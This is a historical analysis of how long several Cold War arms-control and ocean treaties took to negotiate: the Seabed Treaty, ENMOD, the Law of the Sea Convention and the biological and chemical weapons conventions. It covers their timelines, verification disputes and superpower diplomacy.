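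Much of the delay came between October 1969 and April 1970, and little of it was spent persuading smaller states. *Telegram 55038 From the Department of State* (1970) describes the Soviet text of 13 April as almost complete acceptance of changes the United States had proposed the previous autumn and explained again in February. The April text also used amendments Argentina, Canada and Mexico had proposed at the Assembly. Most of the new wording was therefore available before the end of 1969, and the other governments were waiting for the Soviet reply. Once it arrived, the Americans took ten days to consult NATO and submit the text.

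The Assembly's calendar added to the delay. Its regular session opens each autumn, so a treaty that missed the 1969 session would not normally be put to a vote until the 1970 session. A faster Soviet reply might have given delegates more time in Geneva, but it probably would not have brought the vote forward by many weeks.

The Geneva committee accepted the third revision in early September, with only Mexico objecting, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Main Achievement Is Seabed Treaty* (1970). The two superpowers then worked together to find co-sponsors for the Assembly's resolution. The State Department's *Telegram 2548 From the Mission to the United Nations* (1970) shows American and Soviet diplomats comparing lists of supporters in mid-October. They agreed to seek permission to delete the resolution's reference to freedom of the seas, mainly to satisfy Argentina and Canada, whose help they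 wanted in lobbying other governments.

By 28 October twenty members of the committee were ready to co-sponsor. The State Department's *Telegram 2766 From the Mission to the United Nations* (1970) describes some specific remaining problems. The United Arab Republic worried that the new verification article might oblige it to consult Israel before complaining to the Security Council, and asked the superpowers to repeat an earlier assurance that the treaty did not limit its right to complain. An Indian expert wanted the resolution to call for further negotiations, and a Swedish delegate agreed to try to talk him out of it. Canada's ambassador approached Pardo of Malta and thought he would probably agree to co-sponsor.

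Peru and El Salvador voted against the treaty on 7 December 1970, and Ecuador and France abstained. States began signing it on 11 February 1971, and it entered into force on 18 May 1972. The original American draft had required only five ratifications, including those of the governments that would keep the official copies. At Sweden's suggestion, the joint draft raised the number to twenty-two. The treaty also required ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. According to FAS, more than twenty-two states had ratified by the day it took effect, so the last ratification needed was most likely from one of these three, and the higher number probably made little difference to the timing.

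### Whether the changes were worth the delay

The last fourteen months of negotiation did little to make the treaty more effective at keeping nuclear weapons off the seabed. Mexico pointed out that the main nuclear powers were probably the only countries able to start an arms race there, and that declarations by those powers would be enough until a wider ban was ready. SIPRI found it remarkable that no one on the committee asked whether any country would ever want to put such weapons on the seabed. Submarines could already carry missiles and were much harder to find than weapons placed there.

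The changes mattered more to the other parties. They gained an equal vote on amendments and a clearer assurance that signing would not weaken their claims to coastal waters and resources, both useful protections while the law of the sea was unsettled. The verification provisions were less useful, since a country without the right equipment still depended on others being willing to help. The promise of further talks left the superpowers free to decide what they would accept.

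The delay was probably worthwhile, because it did so little harm. Neither superpower seems to have been close to putting nuclear weapons on the seabed, and the final text won a vote of 104 to 2, support that the first joint draft could not have won. If deployment had been close, a delay of fourteen months would have been much harder to justify. The State Department had warned its allies in May 1969 that agreement might become impossible once either side began placing weapons. Faced with imminent deployment, the two governments could have signed their October draft themselves and negotiated the other states' changes afterwards.

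## The Environmental Modification Convention, 1974–1976

The Environmental Modification Convention took 477 days from the identical American and Soviet drafts of August 1975 to the General Assembly's vote in December 1976, which is the 16 months usually cited. The Soviet Union had already submitted a complete draft of its own to the Assembly in September 1974. Counted from that first draft, as for the Seabed Treaty, the convention took 808 days, or more than 26 months. That is longer than the Seabed Treaty took, although most of the weapons the convention banned did not exist.

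The convention restricts the use of environmental modification techniques as weapons against another party. These techniques deliberately manipulate natural processes, for example to cause floods, droughts or earthquakes. The convention does not cover environmental damage from ordinary weapons, and it does not restrict research or peaceful uses.

### From cloud seeding to two drafts

Between 1966 and 1972 the American military seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to make rain. *Possible International Restraints on Environmental Warfare*, a paper Guhin wrote for the National Security Council in August 1974, explains that the aim was to lengthen the rainy season along North Vietnamese infiltration routes in order to soften roads, cause landslides and wash out river crossings. Guhin called the results limited and impossible to quantify.

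Congress began hearings on the subject in 1972. That July the government renounced hostile climate modification. It gave up no capability by doing so, because nobody knew how to change a climate and the promise did not mention weather. A year later the Senate voted 82 to 10 for an international ban on all environmental warfare and on research into it. Studies by the Defense Department and other agencies followed. On 3 July 1974, at the end of a summit in Moscow, President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, agreed to hold talks on "the most effective measures possible to overcome the dangers" of military use of environmental modification. The Carnegie Council's *Environmental War* quotes Edith Brown Weiss of the Brookings Institution, who objected that this wording implied some military uses were acceptable.

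Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, wanted to keep the subject between the two governments. *Minutes of a Senior Review Group Meeting*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, records him telling colleagues on 28 August that Washington was using the bilateral talks "to block discussion of this issue at the UN". The Soviet Union nevertheless introduced its draft at the General Assembly on 24 September, and the Assembly sent the matter to the Geneva disarmament committee by 126 votes to none, with five abstentions. American officials disliked the Soviet text because it could restrict civilian as well as military activities. Elliott and Sonnenfeldt complained to Kissinger in *Environmental Warfare* that it also brought the question to many governments before the two powers had explored it alone.

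| Date | Step | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 July 1974 | Summit statement | – |
| 24 September 1974 | Soviet draft at the General Assembly | 83 |
| 1 November 1974 | First bilateral round opens in Moscow | 38 |
| 24 February 1975 | Second round opens in Washington | 115 |
| 16 June 1975 | Third round opens in Geneva | 112 |
| 21 August 1975 | Identical drafts | 66 |
| 10 December 1976 | General Assembly vote | 477 |
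| 18 May 1977 | Signing opens | 159 |
| 5 October 1978 | Entry into force | 505 |

The three bilateral rounds lasted five, ten and five days, according to the dates in the Department of State Bulletin (1975), so the delegations met for 20 of the 414 days between the summit statement and the identical drafts.

In Moscow the Soviet side repeatedly pressed the Americans to accept its draft or present their own. It also wanted to ban research and development. The Americans refused both and said it was premature even to consider a convention, according to a letter to NATO in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 178 From the Mission to the North Atlantic Treaty Organization* (1975). By spring, however, they had a convention ready. Elliott and Sonnenfeldt noted in *Proposed Contact with the Soviets on CW in the CCD* that Kissinger had cleared it and Washington had coordinated it in NATO. The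 Americans apparently did most of their drafting in those few months.

The same memorandum dealt with chemical weapons, on which the summit had also promised a joint initiative. Those talks had stalled because the United States had not decided whether to build a new kind of nerve agent. The two governments had started on both subjects together but made progress only on environmental modification, where neither had to give up a weapon it valued.

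The identical drafts reached the Geneva committee on 21 August 1975, one in English and one in Russian. The Indian delegate, unable to compare them, asked whether they were a joint initiative, and the Soviet delegate assured him that the texts were the same. The Swedish delegate, Inga Thorsson, welcomed a concrete result in the "almost final hour" of the summer session (Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, *Final Record of the Six Hundred and Eighty-Fourth Meeting*, 1975). The Assembly had asked for a report that autumn, but the committee's next session did not open until 17 February 1976, almost six months later, so the convention missed one Assembly vote and had to wait for the next.

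### The threshold clause

The ban covers only techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects. This threshold began as a compromise inside the American government. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted no restraints but could accept a ban limited to grave effects, which the Defense Department's civilian leaders recommended. The State Department and the arms control agency wanted to prohibit every hostile use and thought nothing less would win multilateral agreement.

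The disagreement was about rain and fog. The threshold would allow local rainmaking and fog control in battle. It would outlaw any climate modification, major changes to the oceans, artificial earthquakes and tsunamis, the steering of hurricanes, and prolonged changes in rainfall. A Defense Department official conceded at the August meeting that the United States could not do most of what the threshold would ban. When someone suggested that earthquakes were already possible, an arms control official replied that they would not work unless the enemy first moved onto the fault.

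Guhin expected critics to say that the United States was giving up "everything except the things we know how to do and have done". Kissinger, in *Possible International Restraints on Environmental Warfare*, warned President Ford of the same criticism but thought it manageable. Both men thought the military case for keeping rainmaking was weak. They still favoured the threshold as an opening position, partly because small operations would be hard to detect, and thought they might have to discuss a wider ban later. Ford agreed, and the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 277* made the threshold American policy on 15 October 1974, two weeks before the first talks.

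With the threshold in place, the two powers did not have to argue about inspection. Under a full ban, the negotiators would have had to agree on a way to verify compliance or admit that there was none. A single aircraft could seed clouds unnoticed, whereas preparations to flood a region or divert an ocean current would probably be visible from outside. Joseph Martin, the American delegate, told the Geneva committee that smaller, shorter or less severe activities were harder to verify. He gave a similar reason for leaving out research, most of which also had civilian uses.

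The Americans could also point out that the summit statement already contained the phrase. The Office of the Historian's *Illustrative Scenarios for Bilateral U.S.-Soviet Talks on Environmental Warfare*, an interagency plan for the talks, advised the delegation to keep to that formula if the Soviet side brought up rainmaking. The drafts changed the statement's wording in one respect, replacing the "and" in "widespread, long-lasting, and severe" effects with "or". Any one of the three was then enough, which made the ban considerably wider.

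It is less clear why the Soviet Union accepted a limited ban after proposing a broad one. Kissinger guessed at two motives, neither of which required a ban on rainmaking: it had wanted something to sign at the summit, or it feared American technology and hoped to learn about it.

Mexico led the opposition to the threshold. Critics argued that a treaty banning only hostile uses with grave effects would implicitly permit those with lesser effects. Soviet delegates had made a similar complaint in 1969 about a partial ban on seabed weapons. The objection was strong because American officials had chosen the threshold knowing that it kept battlefield rainmaking legal. A state that accepts a limited ban does not endorse everything the ban omits, and other laws of war still apply. But a government accused of making rain over a neighbour's roads could reasonably answer that the convention's negotiators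 had considered such operations and chosen not to ban them.

The threshold probably made agreement quicker in Washington but slowed the negotiations in Geneva. One disadvantage Guhin had listed was that a threshold would be much harder to negotiate with many countries than a full ban. The Assembly's 126 votes in 1974 suggest he was right, although voting to commission a treaty is easier than accepting its terms.

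### What the working group changed

In 1976 the Geneva committee gave a working group the task of considering amendments. Martin explained the American position on 4 March, before most of the bargaining. He doubted that banning threats to use the techniques would add much, considered the draft's complaint procedures satisfactory, and called a positive commitment to cooperate on peaceful uses imprudent while their benefits were largely unproven, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 1662 From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* (1976). The other delegations obtained changes on the last two points, but not on threats:

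| Issue | Identical drafts, 1975 | Result in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Stated but undefined | Kept, with agreed definitions |
| Examples of banned effects | Listed in Article II | Listed in a separate understanding |
| Suspected violations | Consultation, then the Security Council | A committee of experts added |
| Peaceful uses | Treaty does not hinder them | Right to exchange scientific information added |
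| Review conferences | None | Periodic reviews |
| Threats of use | Not banned | Not banned |
| Ratifications needed | Left blank | Twenty |

The Consultative Committee of Experts meets only when a party asks it to clarify what a suspicious activity is. This helps countries without their own satellites or weather services, which would otherwise have to take a suspicion straight to the Security Council. The Council still has the power to act on a complaint, and the United States and the Soviet Union each had a veto there.

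The working group's most useful contribution was to say what the threshold meant. The committee attached understandings on four articles, which went to the Assembly with the treaty but are not part of its text. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces the definitions:

- "Widespread" means an area of several hundred square kilometres. A square with sides of 20 kilometres would be enough.
- "Long-lasting" means a period of months, or about a season.
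- "Severe" means that people, natural or economic resources, or other assets suffer serious or significant harm or disruption.

These limits are fairly low, and they may cover more rainmaking than the Defense Department intended. The operations in Southeast Asia were supposed to lengthen a rainy season, so the effects of a successful programme could arguably count as long-lasting, and also as widespread if they covered a large enough area. A complaint would have been hard to prove, though, because the Americans themselves could not measure what their seeding had achieved.

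In a statement to the UN on 1 November 1976, preserved by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, the American delegation described another understanding, under which earthquakes, tsunamis and the other listed phenomena would always meet the threshold if a state caused them for hostile purposes. This answered critics who feared that the threshold would leave even catastrophes permitted, but it did not address smaller operations.

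The preamble also changed. The 1975 drafts expressed a wish "to limit the potential danger to mankind" from environmental warfare. In the final preamble, in the copy at UN Documents, the parties express a wish to prohibit hostile use effectively "in order to eliminate the dangers" and affirm their willingness to work towards that. Opponents of the threshold got their aim into the preamble, but the threshold stayed in Article I, which contains the actual obligation.

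### Votes, ratifications and complaints

The Assembly approved the convention by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions. The votes in favour made up 72 per cent of those taking part, compared with 96 per cent for the Seabed Treaty. The State Department and the arms control agency had correctly predicted that it would be harder to win support for a limited ban, though they were wrong that one could not pass.

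Thirty-four states signed the convention on the first day, 18 May 1977, and it entered into force on 5 October 1978 with its twentieth ratification. The United States had not yet ratified it. President Carter had sent it to the Senate only two weeks earlier, and the Senate took another fourteen months to approve it, by 98 votes to none. It bound the United States from 17 January 1980, more than three years after the Assembly vote. The delay can hardly have come from opposition to the treaty, and apparently ratification was not urgent. The text did not require either superpower to ratify, so other states could bring the convention into force without waiting for them.

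Membership has stayed modest. UNODA counted 78 parties in September 2025, equal to about two-fifths of the UN's membership. Of the 48 states that signed, 16 never ratified, so more than half of the parties joined without having signed. Dislike of the threshold and lack of interest in the subject probably both kept states away, though it is hard to separate their effects.

The first review conference, in 1984, noted with satisfaction that no party had needed the complaint and verification procedures, according to a report on the legal database vLex. No party seems to have made a formal complaint since. This is weak evidence that the treaty restrains anyone, because the only techniques that worked were small-scale ones that mostly fell below its threshold, and American officials had seen little military use for the others even if someone invented them. Martin argued in 1975 that governments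 should ban such weapons before anyone could develop them. That made agreement easy, but it also means that the convention has never been tested by a government with a working weapon and a reason to use it.

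## The Law of the Sea Convention, 1973–1982

Talks at the Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea lasted more than eight years. By 1977, less than halfway through, delegates had broadly acceptable articles on navigation, fishing and offshore oil. The hardest dispute of the remaining years was over mining the deep seabed, an industry that did not yet exist. The delegates never resolved it, and governments rewrote the mining rules in 1994, less than four months before the convention took effect.

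### From the first session to entry into force

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 17 December 1970 | General Assembly decides to hold a conference on the whole law of the sea |
| 1971–1973 | UN seabed committee holds six preparatory sessions |
| 3 December 1973 | Conference opens in New York |
| 20 June 1974 | Work on substance begins in Caracas |
| May 1975 | Committee chairmen issue the first negotiating text |
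| Spring 1976 | Chairmen revise it |
| July 1977 | Conference officers merge the parts into a composite text |
| 1979–1980 | Officers revise the composite text three times |
| 1981 | United States asks for a delay to review the draft |
| August 1981 | Conference accepts the text as its official draft |
| 30 April 1982 | Conference adopts the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions |
| 10 December 1982 | Signing opens in Montego Bay, Jamaica |
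| 28 July 1994 | General Assembly adopts an agreement changing the mining rules |
| 16 November 1994 | Convention enters into force |

The conference was in session for roughly a fifth of this time. The sessions before the vote covered about 630 days, weekends included, according to the dates in the Final Act, the conference's formal record of its work (United Nations, 1982). Some delegates also worked between sessions. A group of about 40, led by the Norwegian minister Jens Evensen, drafted articles on offshore resources, and from 1980 the drafting committee spent some twenty weeks making the six language versions match.

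In a lecture published by Washington Sea Grant (1985), an American official who took part in the ten-week Caracas session recalled it as chaotic. Delegates had no draft to work from at Caracas, and he thought the chaos was one reason they got so much done in 1975.

### Consensus and the package deal in practice

The General Assembly had approved the consensus rule in November 1973, in what delegates called a gentleman's agreement. The conference kept to it for more than eight years, voting on procedure, appointments and invitations to observers, but not on substance until the spring of 1982.

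The superpowers wanted the consensus rule. The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries that had grown to more than 100 members by 1975, nearly had a two-thirds majority on its own. Industrialised states from both East and West had therefore pressed for consensus, according to the Washington Sea Grant lecture. The rule kept the majority from outvoting them, but it also caused part of the delay.

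The package deal also slowed the conference. According to the United Nations record of a 1979 meeting, the president, Hamilton Shirley Amerasinghe of Sri Lanka, confirmed that a delegation could reserve its position on any provision until it was satisfied on other issues it considered vital. A delegation that liked the fishing articles therefore had a reason to withhold its consent, which it could use to bargain over something else. *The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea* (Stevenson and Oxman, 1975), written by two members of the American delegation, reported almost as many major links between issues as there were major issues.

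The composite text of 1977 covered every subject, but the president's memorandum on it (United Nations, 1977) gave it the same informal status as the text of 1975.

### Trading passage through straits for offshore resources

The clearest example of a trade between issues concerned the territorial sea, the band of coastal water over which a state has sovereignty. When the conference began, 66 countries claimed 12 nautical miles and 25 kept to the traditional 3, according to a history by the United Nations (1998). Many coastal states also wanted control over fish and oil much farther out. The American and Soviet governments wanted their warships and aircraft to move freely.

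A 12-mile limit would have put more than 100 straits under national sovereignty. The Strait of Malacca, between the Indian and Pacific Oceans, is 20 miles wide. If the states on each side claim 3 miles, 14 miles of open sea remain between them, but if they claim 12, none remains. Foreign ships would still have had a right of "innocent passage" through the strait, but under that rule submarines have to surface and show their flag, and foreign aircraft have no right to fly overhead.

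Taken separately, neither question had an obvious solution. States along the straits had little reason to let foreign navies pass more freely, and the naval powers had little reason to accept large new zones of coastal control. The convention gave something to each:

- Coastal states could claim a 12-mile territorial sea and an exclusive economic zone reaching 200 miles from shore. Within the zone they control fishing, oil and other resources, while foreign ships and aircraft keep their freedom of movement.
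- Naval powers got "transit passage", a right to sail or fly through straits without stopping, which the coastal state cannot suspend. States along a strait can still designate shipping lanes, with international approval, and enforce international rules on pollution.

American and Soviet military planners were ready for this exchange early on. Fisheries officials resisted longer, because they wanted satisfactory fishing rules before giving up open access to other countries' coasts. In 1974, without consulting the United States, the Soviet government told several Latin American governments that it could accept a 200-mile zone in principle.

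The exchange became less valuable as the conference dragged on. In 1976 the United States passed a law creating its own 200-mile fishing zone. The Washington Sea Grant lecturer thought this gave coastal states what they most wanted from the economic zone without requiring anything in return. Soviet officials felt betrayed, and their deputy foreign minister, Semyon Kozyrev, harangued Henry Kissinger for 25 minutes. Delay weakens a package deal because governments can take what they want before they are bound to give others their share.

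### What delegates had settled by 1977

| Subject | State of the text | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial sea | 12 miles in the 1975 text | Little |
| Straits | Transit passage in the 1975 text | Objections from a handful of strait states |
| Economic zone | 200 miles in the 1975 text | Whether it counted as high seas, settled in 1977 |
| Pollution from ships | Broad agreement by 1976 | Special rules for the Arctic |
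| Continental shelf beyond 200 miles | Principle accepted by many moderates in 1975 | Outer limit, under negotiation until 1980 |
| Boundaries between neighbours | Disputed | Choice of method |
| Deep-seabed mining | 1975 text unacceptable to industrialised states | Who would mine, pay and control |

The navigation articles came largely from small groups outside the formal committees. Fiji and Britain led a group on straits, and the chairman of the second committee drew on that group's work and the Evensen group's for his 1975 text. A year later, according to the CIA's *Report of the US Delegation to the New York Session*, there was a "clear emerging consensus" on most aspects of the articles on navigation, living resources and pollution.

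The composite text came two years and two months after the first text, and the vote came four years and nine months after that. About two-thirds of the drafting time therefore came after the conference had worked out its main navigation and resource rules.

Mining accounts for only part of this. Of the seven groups that took up the hardest questions in 1978, only three dealt with mining. The other four worked on subjects such as maritime boundaries and landlocked countries' access to fish. But by 1981, Treves found irreconcilable differences only in the part of the draft on the international seabed.

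### Who would mine the deep seabed

The minerals were manganese nodules, potato-shaped lumps that contain several metals and lie mostly at depths of 12,000 feet or more. In 1970 the General Assembly declared them part of "the common heritage of mankind", which no state could claim and no one could exploit outside an international regime. Delegates agreed to create an International Seabed Authority but disagreed about what it would do.

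The Group of 77 wanted the Authority to mine the seabed itself, while industrialised countries wanted guaranteed access for their companies, on terms known in advance. In Geneva in 1975 the American delegation suggested a "banking" system, in which an applicant would propose two sites of equal size. The Authority would reserve one site and negotiate the best terms it could for it, while the applicant worked the other under conditions fixed in the treaty. Applicants would not know which site they would keep, so they would have a reason to propose two good ones. The Soviet Union suggested a parallel system, with part of the seabed for the Authority and another part for states.

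Christopher Pinto of Sri Lanka, who chaired the working group, included a parallel system in his draft, but the Group of 77 rejected it and, with little time left, he took it out. He was also revising the articles on how the Authority would make decisions. Stevenson and Oxman thought his private talks were promising, but he had not finished by the deadline for the single text. Western governments were furious at the version that went into the text, which had the Authority mine directly and make arrangements with others only "if it considers it appropriate".

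The finished convention returned to the ideas of 1975. It allowed companies to mine alongside the Enterprise, a new international body that would work for the Authority, and required each company to propose a second site for the Authority to reserve.

The Enterprise would start without money or equipment. Annex IV of the convention required member states to lend it half the cost of its first mine without interest and to guarantee loans for the rest, in proportion to their UN dues. Companies would pay fees and a charge on production or a share of their profits, and might have to sell the Enterprise technology that it could not buy elsewhere. Sebenius, in *Negotiating the Law of the Sea*, argues that delegates could reach such agreements because they valued and expected different things. For example, a company that doubts a mine will ever be very profitable expects to lose little by promising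 a large share of any very high profits, and a government that expects such profits will value the promise.

Countries that mined the same metals on land feared that cheap minerals from the seabed would undercut their exports, so they wanted limits on seabed production. Importing countries, poor as well as rich, stood to lose if those limits kept prices high.

Control of the Authority was at least as contentious. It would have an Assembly, in which every member had one vote, and a smaller Council to supervise mining. The 1975 text gave the Council 36 members and reserved six seats for countries with large investments, advanced technology or heavy imports of the minerals. Important decisions needed two-thirds plus one, or 25 votes, so the six would have needed six more votes to block one. Pinto's unfinished revision would have given nine seats to leading industrialised countries and raised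 the majority to three-quarters. In a Council of the same size, those nine would have needed only one more vote to block a decision. Even that blocking power would have been weak if the Assembly could overrule the Council, as the 1975 text seemed to allow.

From 1978 to 1980 the dispute had three sides. The United States and the Soviet Union had both accepted that there would be an Authority, but not that their opponents might control it. The United States was mainly worried that developing countries would dominate the system, and the Soviet Union that the West would.

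### The American review and the vote

Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981, and his administration asked the conference to wait while it reviewed the entire draft. In the summer of 1980, delegates had planned to decide the draft's formal status at their next session, so the review probably delayed the vote by about a year at most, and the years of stalemate before it had other causes.

The conference tried to partly accommodate the Americans by adopting, along with the convention, a resolution protecting companies and states that had already invested in seabed exploration. This did not satisfy the United States, which wanted the mining system run on free-market principles and asked for a recorded vote. Israel, Turkey and Venezuela joined it in voting against the convention, while Japan and France voted in favour, according to a press commentary in the CIA archives. The Soviet Union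 and Britain abstained. The Soviets objected that the resolution gave American companies an advantage, a complaint the Washington Sea Grant lecturer considered petty, but they still signed the convention that December.

In 1990 the UN Secretary-General began informal consultations on the mining rules, and governments held fifteen meetings over the next four years. The resulting agreement, reached almost 27 years after Malta raised the subject, dropped the members' duty to finance the first mine, the compulsory sale of technology and the production limits. It required the Enterprise to begin with joint ventures and allowed groups of countries with particular interests, including major importers and investors, to block decisions in the Council. Guyana had provided the sixtieth ratification in November 1993, so the convention would enter into force a year later with or without most industrialised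 states. That deadline probably helped governments reach agreement.

### How far the superpowers led

The negotiations were slow despite superpower leadership. In 1966 and 1967 the Soviet Union wrote to about 60 governments proposing a conference to fix a 12-mile territorial sea. At their first meetings on the subject, American and Soviet officials quickly drafted an article on the 12-mile limit and another on free passage through straits, but made less progress on a third, about coastal fishing rights. Gigolaev, in *Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea*, counts both governments among the initiators of the conference that followed.

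Neither superpower had wanted a single conference on all ocean issues. In *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser of the Department of State*, written during the seabed arms talks, Stevenson advised the secretary of state to keep the ocean negotiations apart because "one big conference would dissipate our bargaining strengths". In 1970 President Nixon called for talks in "manageable packages", which the Soviet Union also preferred. That December, however, the General Assembly decided to cover everything at once.

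The two governments had more control over the outer space talks because, in 1966, hardly any other country could send anything into space. At sea, any coastal state could claim a wider limit and interfere with passing ships. An agreement between the two largest navies would not have stopped coastal states from doing so, so the two governments needed the consent of other states, which could ask for something in return.

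A conference on fewer questions might not have been quick either. The United Nations held one in 1960 on only two, the width of the territorial sea and the limits of fishing zones, and it settled neither in six weeks. But the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed on the width then, so the conference's failure does not show what they could have achieved later with joint articles.

The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on navigation until 1977. The United States persuaded the Soviet Union to accept compulsory settlement of many disputes by judges or arbitrators, which it had opposed in almost every earlier negotiation. Once both had most of what they wanted on navigation, they had less reason to cooperate, and they never developed a common position on mining. In 1981 the Soviet Union, until then a firm defender of consensus, suggested an early vote if the American review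 made agreement impossible. It also opposed American attempts to change the mining articles. The Washington Sea Grant lecturer thought this opposition made the changes far harder to obtain, but was unsure whether other countries would have accepted them without it.

Superpower leadership sped up the navigation articles, but the package deal kept them from taking effect while the conference argued over a subject on which the two powers disagreed with each other and with most developing countries.

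### Whether the convention was worth the wait

Defenders of the method point to the number of states that accepted the result. Governments had negotiated the narrower 1958 conventions on the law of the sea more quickly, but most newly independent states never joined them. The 1982 convention had 166 parties by November 2014, according to a United Nations retrospective. Landlocked countries, island nations and naval powers could each benefit from some parts of it, even if they disliked others. Kikugawa (2009) considers the negotiation remarkably successful because participants with such different aims reached an agreement at all.

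States outside the convention also follow many of its rules. Treves argues that the convention, apart from the parts that create institutions, is presumed to reflect customary law, which binds states through general practice rather than ratification. After talks that began in 1986, the United States and the Soviet Union declared in their *Joint Statement* on navigation that they were guided by the convention, years before it came into force. The United States has never ratified the convention, but David and Digeser report in *The United States and the Law of the Sea Treaty* that the Clinton administration decided in 1994 to abide by its terms.

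Critics can reply that the conference spent eight years seeking consensus and then had to vote. Guruswamy wrote that the conference "did not end on a note of absolute triumph". The United States and 22 other countries declined to sign on the first day, according to *The Law of the Sea Convention and Third States*. Much of the convention's later acceptance also depended on the 1994 agreement, so defenders cannot credit it entirely to the original negotiation.

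The delay did less harm than the dates suggest, because governments began using some of the rules before the convention existed. *The Regime of Straits and the Third United Nations Conference*, written during the negotiations, pointed out that the talks had already legitimised 200-mile fishing zones. But this weakens the case for such a long negotiation, because some of the benefits did not depend on finishing it.

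The most serious criticism of the package deal is that it tied rules governments needed immediately to rules for an industry that might never become profitable. Navigation articles that were broadly acceptable in 1977 did not bind anyone as treaty law until 1994. The 1994 agreement changed the mining rules without reopening the rest, so dealing with mining separately was at least technically possible. The Group of 77 would probably have refused to separate the two in 1977. The naval powers wanted free navigation most, and by withholding agreement on it, developing countries could demand a say in who mined the seabed.

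## Biological and chemical weapons: a quick treaty and a slow one

In September 1969 the Soviet Union and its allies submitted a single draft treaty to ban both biological and chemical weapons. The General Assembly approved a ban on biological weapons 27 months later, but the ban on chemical weapons took about 23 years. The same Geneva committee handled both, and many of the same governments led the work. Inspection accounts for most of the difference in time. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, but for the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiators had to agree on how foreign officials would get into military depots and private factories.

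### Splitting the subject

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological and chemical weapons in war but left states free to make and store them. Britain wanted a full ban on biological weapons first. It proposed this in a working paper, as UNODA recounts, and then in a draft treaty of 10 July 1969.

The United States supported the British plan for a separate biological weapons treaty. Many states kept chemical weapons to deter a chemical attack, and American officials argued that these states would not disarm without reliable assurance that others were disarming too. They thought biological weapons posed "less intractable problems", according to the U.S. Department of State's short history, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*. The Soviet Union replied that the Geneva Protocol had covered both kinds of weapon and that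 a separate biological treaty might intensify the chemical arms race. Many non-aligned countries also opposed the split, as the arms control organisation NTI notes.

The official reason for separating the subjects was verification. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer 1990), a guide to the talks from the UN's disarmament research institute, is somewhat sceptical of this explanation. Armed forces considered biological weapons too unpredictable to be of much use, but still valued chemical weapons and were reluctant to give them up.

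On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological warfare unconditionally and ordered a plan for disposing of American stocks. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce. The United States was now asking other countries to give up only weapons it had already renounced.

The Soviet Union changed its position on 30 March 1971, when it and its allies introduced a draft limited to biological weapons and toxins. The Press' *Germ warfare pact nearer* (1971), a New Zealand newspaper report, called this a sudden change after two years of criticism.

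| Date | Step | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July 1969 | British draft: biological weapons only | – |
| 19 September 1969 | Soviet-bloc draft: both kinds of weapon | 71 |
| 30 March 1971 | Soviet-bloc draft: biological weapons and toxins only | 557 |
| 5 August 1971 | Identical American and Soviet drafts | 128 |
| 28 September 1971 | Geneva committee concludes its negotiations | 54 |
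| 16 December 1971 | General Assembly vote | 79 |
| 10 April 1972 | Signing opens | 116 |
| 26 March 1975 | Entry into force | 1,080 |

The convention took 889 days from the British draft, longer than the Seabed Treaty or ENMOD. Governments spent the first 628 days disagreeing about whether to have a separate treaty. After the Soviet reversal, the remaining work took 261 days.

### A ban without inspectors

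The convention forbids parties to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents and toxins, except in types and quantities that peaceful purposes justify. Parties had nine months from its entry into force to destroy what they had or convert it to peaceful use. A party that suspects another of cheating can consult it or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The convention has 15 articles. The whole treaty is barely half as long as one article of the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, Tuzmukhamedov's legal history for the United Nations.

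Governments knew that the treaty left out stronger international controls. Hansard (1971) records that in November 1971 a British member of parliament asked whether ministers would try to restore an automatic investigation by the UN Secretary-General after any complaint of a biological attack. France abstained when the Assembly approved the treaty by 110 votes to none, partly because it considered the international controls inadequate. In *Reflections of a negotiator on the BTWC Ad Hoc Group*, Mathews, who later advised Australia's delegations on both treaties, writes that several states had regrets as soon as the talks closed.

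The weakness became visible in April 1979, when an anthrax outbreak killed at least 64 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. People argued about the cause for decades, but the Federation of American Scientists thinks it was probably an airborne release from a biological weapons laboratory. The Soviet Union was secretly developing biological weapons. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing dual-use technologies* that defectors exposed the programme, which the convention had failed to detect.

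Parties later tried to add the missing verification measures. A group of experts studied possible measures in 1992 and 1993, and a special conference in 1994 set up another group to negotiate a binding agreement. That effort failed, so leaving inspection for later had not made it easier to negotiate. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected one proposed method because it might reveal proprietary information.

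If negotiators had insisted on inspections in 1971, there would probably have been no treaty, because the Soviet government opposed intrusive inspection until the 1980s. The United States would have disarmed even without a treaty. The convention gave other governments a legal rule to cite against Soviet violations but no way to detect them.

A dispute over chemical weapons also delayed the biological treaty after the vote. Nixon sent the convention to the Senate in August 1972, but the Foreign Relations Committee held it back to settle first whether the Geneva Protocol covered tear gas and herbicides. The convention could not enter into force without American, British and Soviet ratification, so the dispute kept it from binding any country for more than two years. The Senate approved both the convention and the protocol unanimously in December 1974.

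### Early chemical drafts and the failed bilateral talks

The biological treaty obliged its parties to keep negotiating on chemical weapons. In 1972 the Soviet bloc submitted a chemical draft on the same model, which relied on consultation between the parties and, as a last resort, the Security Council. Most Western governments found this unacceptable. If they had agreed, there might have been a treaty within a year or two, but they would have had to take the Soviet government's word that it had destroyed tens of thousands of tons of weapons. The Soviet Union kept running a biological weapons programme in breach of the biological treaty, which suggests that Western governments were right to refuse.

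Japan tried to get around the problem in 1974 with a draft that would have banned only some chemicals at first and added others as verification methods improved. A British draft of 1976 included on-site inspection but did not explain it in detail or define chemical weapons clearly.

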